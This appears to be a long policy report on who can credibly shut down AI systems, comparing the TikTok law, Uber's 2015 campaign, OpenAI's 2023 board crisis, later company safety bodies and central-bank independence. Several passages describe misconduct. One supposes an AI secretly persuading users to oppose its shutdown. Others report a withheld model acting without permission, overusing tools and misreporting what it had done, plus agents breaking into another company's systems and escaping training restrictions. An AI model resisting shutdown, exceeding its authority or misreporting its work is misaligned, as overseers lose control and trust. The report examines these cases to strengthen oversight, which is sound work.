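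TikTok went offline in the United States that weekend. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, recounts that it was back before many people noticed, with a message on the screen for returning users. On his first day in office, 20 January, Trump ordered a delay in enforcing the law, and he later extended the delay four times.

| Order issued | Enforcement delayed until |
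|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Later in September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The fifth order, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), lists the dates of the first four. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture on 22 January 2026. That was a year and three days after the law's deadline. The law let the president extend the deadline once, by at most 90 days (to 19 April 2025), and only if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

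### One office controlled enforcement

The fixed date made the decision harder for Congress to reverse, since changing it required another law. But the prohibition could stop TikTok only if app stores and hosting companies feared the penalties. The bill that the House passed in March 2024 relied on the attorney general to investigate violations and bring cases, and named no other enforcer. The president chooses the attorney general and can dismiss them. The president also decided whether to grant the 90-day extension and whether a sale met the law's conditions, so anyone who wanted TikTok to keep running had to persuade only the president.

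At first the penalties frightened companies. They could reach $5,000 for each user who accessed the app through a violation, or $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple removed TikTok from its App Store and restored it only after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, said her department would not enforce the law, according to AppleInsider.

Bondi's letters to the companies did more than promise to wait. In a 5 April letter to Apple, the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), she argued that the law had to be read so that it didn't infringe on the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs. Trump had determined that an "abrupt shutdown" would interfere with his duties in those areas. The department also said it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against Apple for the period covered, presumably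 to reassure Apple that a later administration could not sue.

Lawfare, a site about national-security law, called the letters' main claims astonishing in their implications for executive power. Savage's *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show* says they portray Trump as having nullified the law. If Bondi was right, a statute can't fully protect a shutdown that the president regards as a matter of foreign policy. Even if she was wrong, someone still had to be able to take the matter to court.

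Biden declined to enforce the deadline before Trump did. Although he had signed the law, he said he would leave enforcement to his successor (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). He had only one day left in office, so he risked little by doing this. Bank supervisors have also declined to act when they had clear grounds to, even where the law gave them less discretion.

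Congress could have spread enforcement power more widely, for example by letting state attorneys general bring cases. That would have made the law harder for one politician to suspend, but it would also have let a single state official with a grudge or an upcoming election sue a company that the federal government had good reason to spare.

The delay had a reasonable defence. The law's sponsors said they wanted TikTok to continue under different owners, and it did. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok closes deal to form new American entity, dodging US shutdown* reports that ByteDance kept 19.9% of the joint venture, while Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX took 15% each. ByteDance's share is just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell in 2020 without result, so the threat of a ban in the 2024 law probably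 helped to produce the deal, even though the sale missed the law's deadline. A delay may be acceptable when the remedy is a change of ownership, but if an AI system is too dangerous to run, an extra year of operation is the harm that the shutdown was supposed to prevent.

### Whether users influenced the president

Trump may have spared TikTok for reasons that had little to do with its users. His lawyers cited foreign policy, and a president negotiating with China might value control over the timing of a sale. Before taking office, he had promised a deal to save the app, and the sale gave American investors a valuable business. Users had made their calls in March 2024 to Congress, ten months before he took office, and there is no direct evidence that the calls influenced him.

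His change of position doesn't settle the matter either. Trump had tried to ban TikTok himself in August 2020, but courts blocked the prohibitions. He could have changed his mind because the app had become popular with voters, because his foreign-policy aims had changed, or because he saw a deal he liked. *TikTok Avoids US Ban As ByteDance Seals Majority American-Owned Venture* (Gairola, 2026) quotes him as saying he was "Happy To Have Helped" when the sale closed. He could have said that to please users or to take credit for a business deal.

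These explanations overlap, because saving an app brings more political credit when many people use it. Biden's campaign had joined TikTok in February 2024 to reach young voters, while his officials were helping to write the bill. Politicians could see the value of TikTok's users without getting calls from them. It seems most plausible that the number of users made a rescue attractive to Trump and that the in-app campaign contributed little. There is too little evidence to say how much users mattered compared with China or the investors.

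Whatever Trump's reasons were, the law had the same weakness. A future president could suspend the shutdown of an AI system to please its users, help a donor or gain leverage in trade talks. An arrangement that only protected the attorney general from angry users would not prevent the last two.

### Uber's campaign in New York

The ride-hailing company Uber had more success with an in-app campaign in July 2015. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, supported a plan to cap the growth of services like Uber for a year while the city studied traffic. On 16 July, Uber added an option called "De Blasio's Uber" to its New York app. Quartz reports that it showed what Uber called a rough estimate of waiting times under the cap. Riders who selected it saw a message attacking the plan. In it, Uber asked them to email the mayor and the City Council to say no, according to The Washington Times (2015).

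A spokesman for de Blasio accused Uber of "ugly and disingenuous tactics" (Fox 5 NY, *Uber takes on de Blasio*, 2015). On 22 July the city dropped the cap for the time being and agreed to a four-month study without it (Kokalitcheva, *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor*, 2015).

The six-day campaign won Uber only a postponement. City officials said they might still impose a cap later, according to The Daily Beast's *Uber Beats City Hall* (2015). Uber had also bought television advertisements, so the city's retreat doesn't show how much the in-app feature achieved. But the company had given riders a specific loss to complain about, named the person responsible, and offered them a way to contact him while he could still change his mind.

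### When users make effective allies

Uber and TikTok were trying to use what political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen call "platform power." Their 2020 paper, *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, defines it as a source of political influence for large companies that control how great numbers of consumers get goods, services and information. Policymakers treat such companies with deference. In an interview with the political-science site Good Authority, Thelen says that this power goes well beyond lobbying and campaign contributions, and that companies exercise it by mobilizing their users.

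On this theory, a company may benefit without running a campaign, because policymakers who expect consumers to object may never propose a restriction. Nobody sent GPT-4o's users an official notice asking them to protest, but their reaction in 2025 still changed OpenAI's plans. An in-app notice can turn this kind of loyalty into calls to officials at a time the company chooses, but it can't make officials see the calls as a reason to give in.

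The comparison between Uber and TikTok suggests why such campaigns sometimes fail. Uber's message was about waiting times, and the city was worried about traffic, so the campaign did not make the traffic problem look worse. TikTok's notice demonstrated the influence that legislators feared. A chatbot company that asked users to oppose a shutdown would also risk confirming regulators' fears if they were worried about manipulation. The risk would be smaller if they were worried about a flaw that helped people write computer viruses.

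New Yorkers who liked Uber also had one person to blame, the mayor, whose name was in the app. The first TikTok bill had the votes of 352 members of Congress from both parties, so an angry user had no obvious party to punish. Members could also tell callers that the app would survive if ByteDance sold it. By January 2025, one president could take the credit for saving TikTok or the blame for losing it. These cases suggest giving shutdown decisions to a body with several members and letting it offer a way to restore service, but two campaigns are weak evidence for a general rule.

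### A company's campaign and an AI system's campaign

People at TikTok decided to run the campaign and wrote the notice. The app delivered it but had no aim of its own, so this report counts the pressure as coming from people. TikTok's recommendation system may also have shaped the response by making users more attached to the app.

Because a company ran the campaign, Congress knew whom to hold responsible. Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, wrote to TikTok the same day to ask for internal documents about who had approved the campaign. A TikTok vice-president answered within four days and denied that China's Communist Party was involved. Members of Congress could read the notice, publicly dispute its wording, and ask the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether it had deceived children.

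An AI system that aimed to avoid shutdown could try to recruit defenders out of public view. It could speak privately to each user over several weeks and give each one a different reason to object. If nobody at the company had ordered the campaign, investigators would have no approval documents to request. They would have to find the pattern in conversation logs, which the company might not keep or might be reluctant to release for privacy reasons. Legislators might mistake users' calls for independent objections and give them more weight than they gave calls from TikTok's users.

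The AI system would have disadvantages too. TikTok could send its chief executive to lobby legislators and pay lawyers to take its case to the Supreme Court. The AI system would need people to do these things for it, and its developer could retrain it after discovering what it was doing.

A company could also combine the two methods by instructing its chatbot to bring up a proposed shutdown in conversation. Users might think the chatbot was pleading for itself when it was lobbying for the company. Training the model not to resist shutdown would not reliably prevent this, because the company could describe the instruction as ordinary customer information. A rule against campaigning inside a product while its shutdown is under consideration would cover both the chatbot and a notice like TikTok's. It would have to allow a plain announcement that the service might end, because users need time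 to save their work and are entitled to object. In the United States, such a rule would probably face its own free-speech challenge.

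## OpenAI's board in November 2023 and company safety bodies since

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him five days later under pressure from employees rather than users, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was about who should run the company; nobody had proposed shutting down an AI system, and none took part. But the directors also had the authority to halt OpenAI's models, and on paper they were unusually independent.

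### A board with no duty to investors

In 2023 a nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, including the subsidiary that sold ChatGPT and raised money. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits all humanity. OpenAI warned investors that this mission came before profit and that it would be wise to think of their investment as a donation.

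A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. According to OpenAI (2023), most of the directors were independent, and those directors held no equity. Tasha McCauley, one of them, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

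The directors also depended on Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 and supplied its computing power. Of the six features of insulation, the directors had excellent protection against removal but almost no independent budget or source of information.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to his sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had waited until several departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors then asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and didn't send the memo to Altman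 because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. Its announcement gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relays a report of three more departures, including the director of research.

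McCauley testified that over the weekend, directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Helen Toner, another independent director, replied that it would be consistent. The board also briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more receptive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended.

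On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Meanwhile, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left with them. Nadella later testified that he wanted to prevent OpenAI's collapse and the loss of Microsoft's investment, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

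By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed their decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* lists Murati and Sutskever among the signatories. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft had indicated it wouldn't object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

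The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the third independent director, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Musk's lawyer later questioned Altman about his conditions for returning. According to Luciano-Adams, these included removing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval.

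### Why legal independence was not enough

A mass resignation is usually hard to organise because each person risks losing a salary. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that Salesforce's chief executive was also pursuing OpenAI's staff. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. The independent directors held no shares, which shielded them from that incentive but not from pressure by employees who had it. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

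The threat worked without putting the directors' income or legal authority at risk. If they had refused to give in and everyone had kept their word, the directors would have controlled a company with 23 employees. The other 747 could have continued similar research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even directors who cared only about the mission might therefore have given in, because holding out might have left them with less influence over AI.

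Insulation doesn't help when others can make the decision useless. If staff can rebuild the same system for a competitor, a shutdown prevents much less harm than pH in the earlier illustration. A company may be better placed when suspending a model than when dismissing a chief executive, since departing engineers cannot lawfully take the model's weights with them. But Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it.

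Toner's reply to the executives was at least consistent with the board's design. A nonprofit that puts safety above its company's survival must be willing, in some circumstances, to let the company fail. Sutskever agreed that he could imagine such extreme circumstances but said that the situation in November 2023 was definitely not one of them. Directors who think they have reached that point need to convince other people of it, and the board's statement about candour was far too vague to do so.

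The directors had kept their plans secret so that Altman couldn't stop them, which left nobody outside the board ready to defend the decision when it became public. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from Murati, so publishing the evidence might have exposed her, though it isn't clear that this was why the board stayed silent. By Monday, she and Sutskever had both signed the letter opposing the decision their material had supported. Specific examples might have persuaded some employees to wait, although many would still have had money at stake and preferred Altman as their boss.

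Altman described the outcome in similar terms on a 2024 podcast, which Musk's lawyer played in court. He said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. In court he added that, technically, the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is legally correct, but the board rehired him and appointed its successors under a threat that the company would be destroyed.

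### The case that the staff were right

The reversal may have corrected a bad decision. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. He had relied heavily on what Murati told him and had not checked her claims with the people involved. For example, his memo accused Altman of lying about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review, but he never spoke to the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't interviewed several others named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

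The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The investigators concluded that a breakdown of trust had led to Altman's dismissal, and that the old board had acted within its discretion. But they found that his conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive anyone and regretted the misunderstandings.

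First-hand evidence also supports the old board's complaint. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati describes Altman telling different people opposite things and says he was sometimes deceptive with her. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them, and that Altman disagreed with their assessments. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that a nonprofit board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. The jury found for OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but Musk's lawsuit was about whether the company had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right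 about Altman.

The directors may have had good grounds for concern but investigated them badly. The staff could not tell, because most had not seen the memo. They did know how much they valued Altman and how badly the company would suffer without him, and the board had underestimated both. Their letter was good evidence of V but not of whether he had been candid.

Even the 97% signing rate is hard to interpret. Under Lohmann's rule, a protest that includes moderates deserves attention, and almost every moderate at OpenAI must have signed. But signing carried little risk once Microsoft had offered jobs, and refusing became more conspicuous with each new signature. A decision-maker who received a similar letter about a model would learn more by asking employees privately what they thought was wrong with the order.

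Employees would not necessarily defend a model as they defended Altman. Blake Lemoine got no support from his colleagues at Google, and some AI researchers would sooner quit because their company ignored a serious danger than because it stopped its product. But employees would have a similar financial incentive, since suspending a company's main model for months could reduce the value of their shares, and competitors would again be eager to hire them.

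### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI now has a separate Safety and Security Committee. Altman led it until September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) attributes the change to concern about conflicts of interest. The other members then were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Sony's former general counsel Nicole Seligman. Peters reported in The Verge that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns.

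In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received a 26% stake. Because the nonprofit held charitable assets, OpenAI negotiated the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on the condition that the committee have several protections. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, uses a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The table compares the two, using Jennings's published conditions and Anthropic's 2023 description of its trust.

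| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A committee of the Foundation's board | A group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic |
| Who chooses members | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Security of office | Depends on the Foundation's board | One-year terms |
| Power over a model | Can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds allow it | No direct power; elects and removes some company directors, with its share rising in stages to a majority |
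| Who can weaken it | The Foundation's board, though OpenAI must notify Delaware of major governance changes | A large enough supermajority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent |

OpenAI's committee has a more direct role in the decision, since it can stop a release itself. Jennings also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but may only observe meetings of the company's board.

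The separation between those two boards is thin. Jennings required only two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. Most of the people who can overrule or replace the committee may therefore also be responsible for the company's commercial success. Like the 2023 board, the committee also depends on the candour of company leaders, who brief it on safety evaluations. Its explicit power is to halt a "release", which fits an unreleased model much better than one that millions of people already use.

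Anthropic's trustees are further from daily decisions. If they wanted a model suspended and the chief executive refused, they would have to persuade the company's directors or replace those they had elected, which could take too long in an emergency. The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from management, but the shareholders' override is a serious limit. Anthropic presents it as a safeguard in case an experimental design turns out to be flawed. That is reasonable, since a trust nobody could correct would have the problem Maskin and Tirole identified in officials nobody can remove. But the override gives the final say to shareholders, who would lose money in a shutdown.

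The attorneys general can now insist that OpenAI keep its promises about the committee, even if every director and employee would prefer to drop them. This is an important addition to the arrangements of 2023, but it doesn't give the committee control over staff or computing power. Neither company has published a plan for keeping essential engineers at work during a disputed suspension, and a body with the power to halt a model will need one if the engineers object.

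### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The launch had been days or weeks away, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but did worse in two areas of OpenAI's safety tests. It sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily,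 and says that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

It is unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it, but CBS News, the Wall Street Journal's account and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attribute it only to OpenAI. None of them credits Altman, the board or the Safety and Security Committee. The case therefore shows that OpenAI can stop a model shortly before launch, but it is no evidence that the committee can stop one against management's wishes.

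OpenAI withheld the model from the public but did not say that it had deleted it. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the company may use the underlying model as the basis for further training. OpenAI would then lose much less than if it had abandoned the work.

GPT-6.1 Astra's lack of public users probably also helped. Nobody had built a business around the model or come to regard it as a friend, so nobody had a loss to describe. People who wanted an advanced model could use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A decision made before release can avoid the kind of opposition that the suspension of Claude Fable 5 met within days.

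But OpenAI had other reasons to hold back. Its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and a different model had got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains. Altman had recently joined calls for slower development. A new model that exceeded its authority would have been especially embarrassing that month, so public pressure may have favoured stopping the release. The decision still had a commercial cost, because OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. One case can't show how much of the difference came from having no users.

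The general argument for deciding before release is still strong. A developer can run many of its tests before launch, so if it waits until afterwards, it will often have the same evidence but face more opposition to a shutdown. It should set its release standard before it announces a date, because customers and investors can also become attached to a product that has only been promised.

One disadvantage of early decisions is that outsiders cannot check them. If OpenAI set the bar too high and withheld a useful model, or quietly lowered the bar for the next one, the public wouldn't know. Publishing the test results and the standard would help with both problems. Some faults also appear only in public use. Outside researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards after its launch, so a company needs to be able to withdraw a model even if it tested the model carefully.

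A model can also gain supporters inside the company before its release. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work with the original Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Engineers who rely on an unreleased model every day may resist losing it just as customers would, and they could threaten to quit, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A safety review just before public launch comes too late to prevent this. Before letting engineers use the model, the company would have to decide under what conditions it would withdraw it.

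## Central banks: independence, its evidence and its limits

A company can decide in advance when it would withdraw a model and still back down when the time comes. Governments have the same difficulty keeping promises of low inflation. A central bank lowers inflation mainly by raising interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive, slows business and puts some people out of work. This harm often comes before inflation falls, so a politician facing an election has good reason to put off raising rates. Most rich countries have therefore given control of interest rates to officials whom politicians can't easily dismiss, and economists have debated the results for decades.

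### The promise a government can't keep

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government may break a sensible promise even if nobody pressures it and it wants only what the public wants. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that people not live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect houses there. But if enough people build there anyway, dams become worth their cost and the government builds them. People foresee this and ignore the announcement. The government ends up paying for dams it never wanted, even though it made the best available choice at each stage.

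Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the same argument for inflation in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, published in 1983. In the usual textbook version, the government picks the inflation rate that makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation in percent a year, and the best rate is zero. Output, y, is the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than its normal level. The government would like output to be k percent above normal, perhaps because taxes or monopolies keep normal output too low. The weight λ (lambda) is how much it cares about output compared with inflation. Output depends on whether inflation surprises people:

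y = π − πᵉ + ε

πᵉ is the inflation that people expect when they agree on wages. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms and they hire more. The last term, ε (epsilon), is a shock such as a bad harvest or a sudden rise in the oil price. It averages zero, and the government sees it before choosing π, but workers and firms have to agree on wages before they see it.

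By the time the government chooses, πᵉ is fixed. Putting the second equation into the first and minimising the loss gives

π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ)

People know that the government will behave this way, so they expect the average of this expression. Since ε averages zero, πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which simplifies to πᵉ = λk. Putting that back into the government's choice gives

π = λk − [λ/(1 + λ)]ε

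The first term, λk, is the inflation bias. People expect this inflation, so it doesn't raise average output above normal. The second term is useful because it lets the government soften the effect of shocks on output.

Suppose k = 4, λ = 0.5 and there is no shock. If the government promises zero inflation, people believe the promise and the government keeps it, the loss is 4. Once people believe the promise, the government is tempted to break it, because its best choice is then inflation of 1.33%, which raises output and cuts the loss to 2.67. But if people expect the government to break its promise, inflation is 2%, output doesn't rise and the loss is 6, so everyone would be better off if the government couldn't break it.

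The inflation bias in this model arises without any pressure from voters or lobbyists. An official with a job for life and the same k and λ as the government would produce the same 2% inflation. Protection from dismissal therefore can't remove the bias by itself, and the official also needs different aims or a rule that limits their choice.

### Rogoff's remedy and what it costs

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff argued that society should appoint a central banker who cares less about output, relative to inflation, than the public does, and then not interfere with that person's decisions. The table shows the effect of lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 when k is 4. The last two rows assume a shock that would reduce output by 3% if the central bank did nothing unexpected.

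| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation (λk) | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Change in inflation to offset a shock | 0.33ε | 0.09ε |
| Effect of the shock left in output | 0.67ε | 0.91ε |
| Inflation when ε = −3 | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Output when ε = −3 | 2.0% below normal | 2.7% below normal |

Inflation moves in the opposite direction to the shock. The stricter banker almost eliminates the inflation bias but helps much less in a recession. The benefit of lower average inflation is the same every year, while a weak response does more harm when the shocks are larger. With these invented numbers, the public is better off with the stricter banker unless the standard deviation of the shocks is above about 6.6% of output. Rogoff found that the best banker gives output some weight, but less than the public does.

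Susanne Lohmann, whose model of protest appeared earlier, also addressed this problem in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government appoints a strict central banker but can overrule that person if it accepts a fixed penalty. The government would accept the penalty only when a shock is extreme. Knowing this, the banker responds to extreme shocks by giving way just enough to avoid being overruled. The power to overrule, even with a penalty attached, can therefore correct the worst decisions without being used.

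Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), doubted that the problem existed in the form Barro and Gordon described. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), he wrote that central bankers he knew did not try to push output above normal, and without that aim (k = 0) the model has no inflation bias. Bennett McCallum raised a different objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995). A government that cannot keep a promise about inflation may not keep a promise to leave the central bank alone either, so delegation may only move the problem. This is more serious the easier it is for the government to take the power back.

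### Where the parallel with shutdown holds

Businesses that depend on an AI system can create the same problem as houses on the flood plain. If a regulator announces that it will suspend any system that fails a certain safety test, businesses that believe the announcement keep a backup, while the rest build everything around one system. By the time that system fails the test, suspending it would do so much damage that keeping it on looks reasonable. As with inflation, everyone can see in advance that the decision-maker will be tempted to avoid a painful act.

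Dependence raises V in the earlier illustration, and insulation doesn't change V. Rogoff's remedy would be to appoint someone who gives users' losses less weight than users do, or to require this by law. Such a person would be more believable before the crisis, but would sometimes shut down a system that people were right to want. Rogoff's table shows the same trade-off, with the strict banker allowing a deeper recession.

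A body with the power to halt AI systems would find it very hard to earn the reputation that makes a central bank's promises believable. The Fed's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, and the government publishes inflation figures every month, so after a few years anyone can see whether inflation has been close to the target. The AI body might use its power once in ten years, and a disaster that it prevented would never show up in any figures.

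Central banks can also reverse a mistaken quarter-point rise in interest rates at their next meeting, though some of the people who lost jobs won't get them back. Suspending an AI system is fairly similar, but deleting one isn't, and leaving a dangerous system running may be irreversible too. A shutdown body could come closer to a central bank's position if it regularly published risk assessments of every major system and could take smaller steps, such as limiting who can use a system or what it can connect to. It would then make many decisions that outsiders could compare with what happened afterwards, even if it never ordered a full shutdown.

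### The tools of independence

The Fed combines most of the features of insulation described earlier. The president nominates its seven governors and the Senate confirms them for 14-year terms. One term normally expires every two years, so a president can't replace the whole board at once unless governors leave early. The president can remove governors only "for cause". The governors share decisions on interest rates with five of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Bank presidents, whom the US president doesn't appoint, and the chair has one of the twelve votes in those decisions.

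The Fed pays its expenses from its own income, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its budget. Its legal mandate is maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. That is narrow compared with what a finance ministry does, but the goals can conflict, and the law doesn't define stable prices, so the Fed itself chose to aim for 2% inflation. It announces each interest rate decision with a short explanation and the names of any members who voted against it, and publishes minutes three weeks later. A member who gave in to a call from the White House would still have to defend the vote in economic terms.

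In Britain, by contrast, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter explaining why. The Treasury can take over interest-rate decisions in extreme economic circumstances, but its order lapses unless Parliament approves it within 28 days. This power is close to the override in Lohmann's model, since a government can use it only in public and with some political damage to itself.

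Legal tools don't help if politicians can let the whole institution expire. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816. Private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, so presidents had little control over it, but its charter had an end date. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the charter and then easily won re-election. After the charter expired, the country had no central bank for almost 80 years. Jackson could end the bank by blocking its renewal, without changing its rules or replacing its directors. People who propose an expiry date for emergency powers over AI should expect opponents to use the same tactic.

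### Does independence lower inflation?

The best-known evidence is Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's 1993 paper, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, which compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 on a 1-to-4 scale of legal independence. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, at the top of the scale, and about 7.6% and 8.5% in New Zealand and Spain, at the bottom. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence. Growth was also not noticeably less stable in countries with independent central banks, although Rogoff's model predicts that it would be.

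This seemed to be a benefit with no drawback, and it influenced governments that were rewriting their central-bank laws in the 1990s. But sixteen countries is a very small sample, and Germany and Switzerland differ from Spain and New Zealand in more than their central banks. In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron studied 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. After they controlled for openness to trade, government debt and past inflation, among other factors, legal independence explained very little of the difference in inflation. More recent evidence is more favourable to independence. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied up to 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation.

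In two papers from 1993 and 1995, Adam Posen offered a different explanation of the original pattern. Low inflation needs political support, and he thought much of that support came from banks and other financial firms, which tend to lose from inflation. Where the financial sector is united and has good access to politicians, it gets both an independent central bank and low inflation. Posen measured this with four features of a country, including whether it had a federal system and whether ordinary banks could also deal in securities. His measure predicted both independence and inflation, and once he had accounted for it, independence did not help predict inflation.

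It's difficult to choose between these explanations by comparing countries, because countries don't adopt central-bank laws at random. Germany's memory of hyperinflation could have produced both its independent central bank and its low inflation. Posen's measure has the same weakness, since a country's banking rules also have political causes. Independence probably helps keep inflation low, but the early comparisons seem to have exaggerated how much it does by itself.

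Posen's argument poses a problem for insulating shutdown decisions, because central banks have the support of banks, savers and pensioners, and an AI shutdown has no such obvious supporters. Insurers, companies that would be liable for damage, or security teams might sometimes defend a shutdown, but the security experts who spoke up about Claude Fable 5 wanted it back.

### How pressure reaches central banks, and what it does

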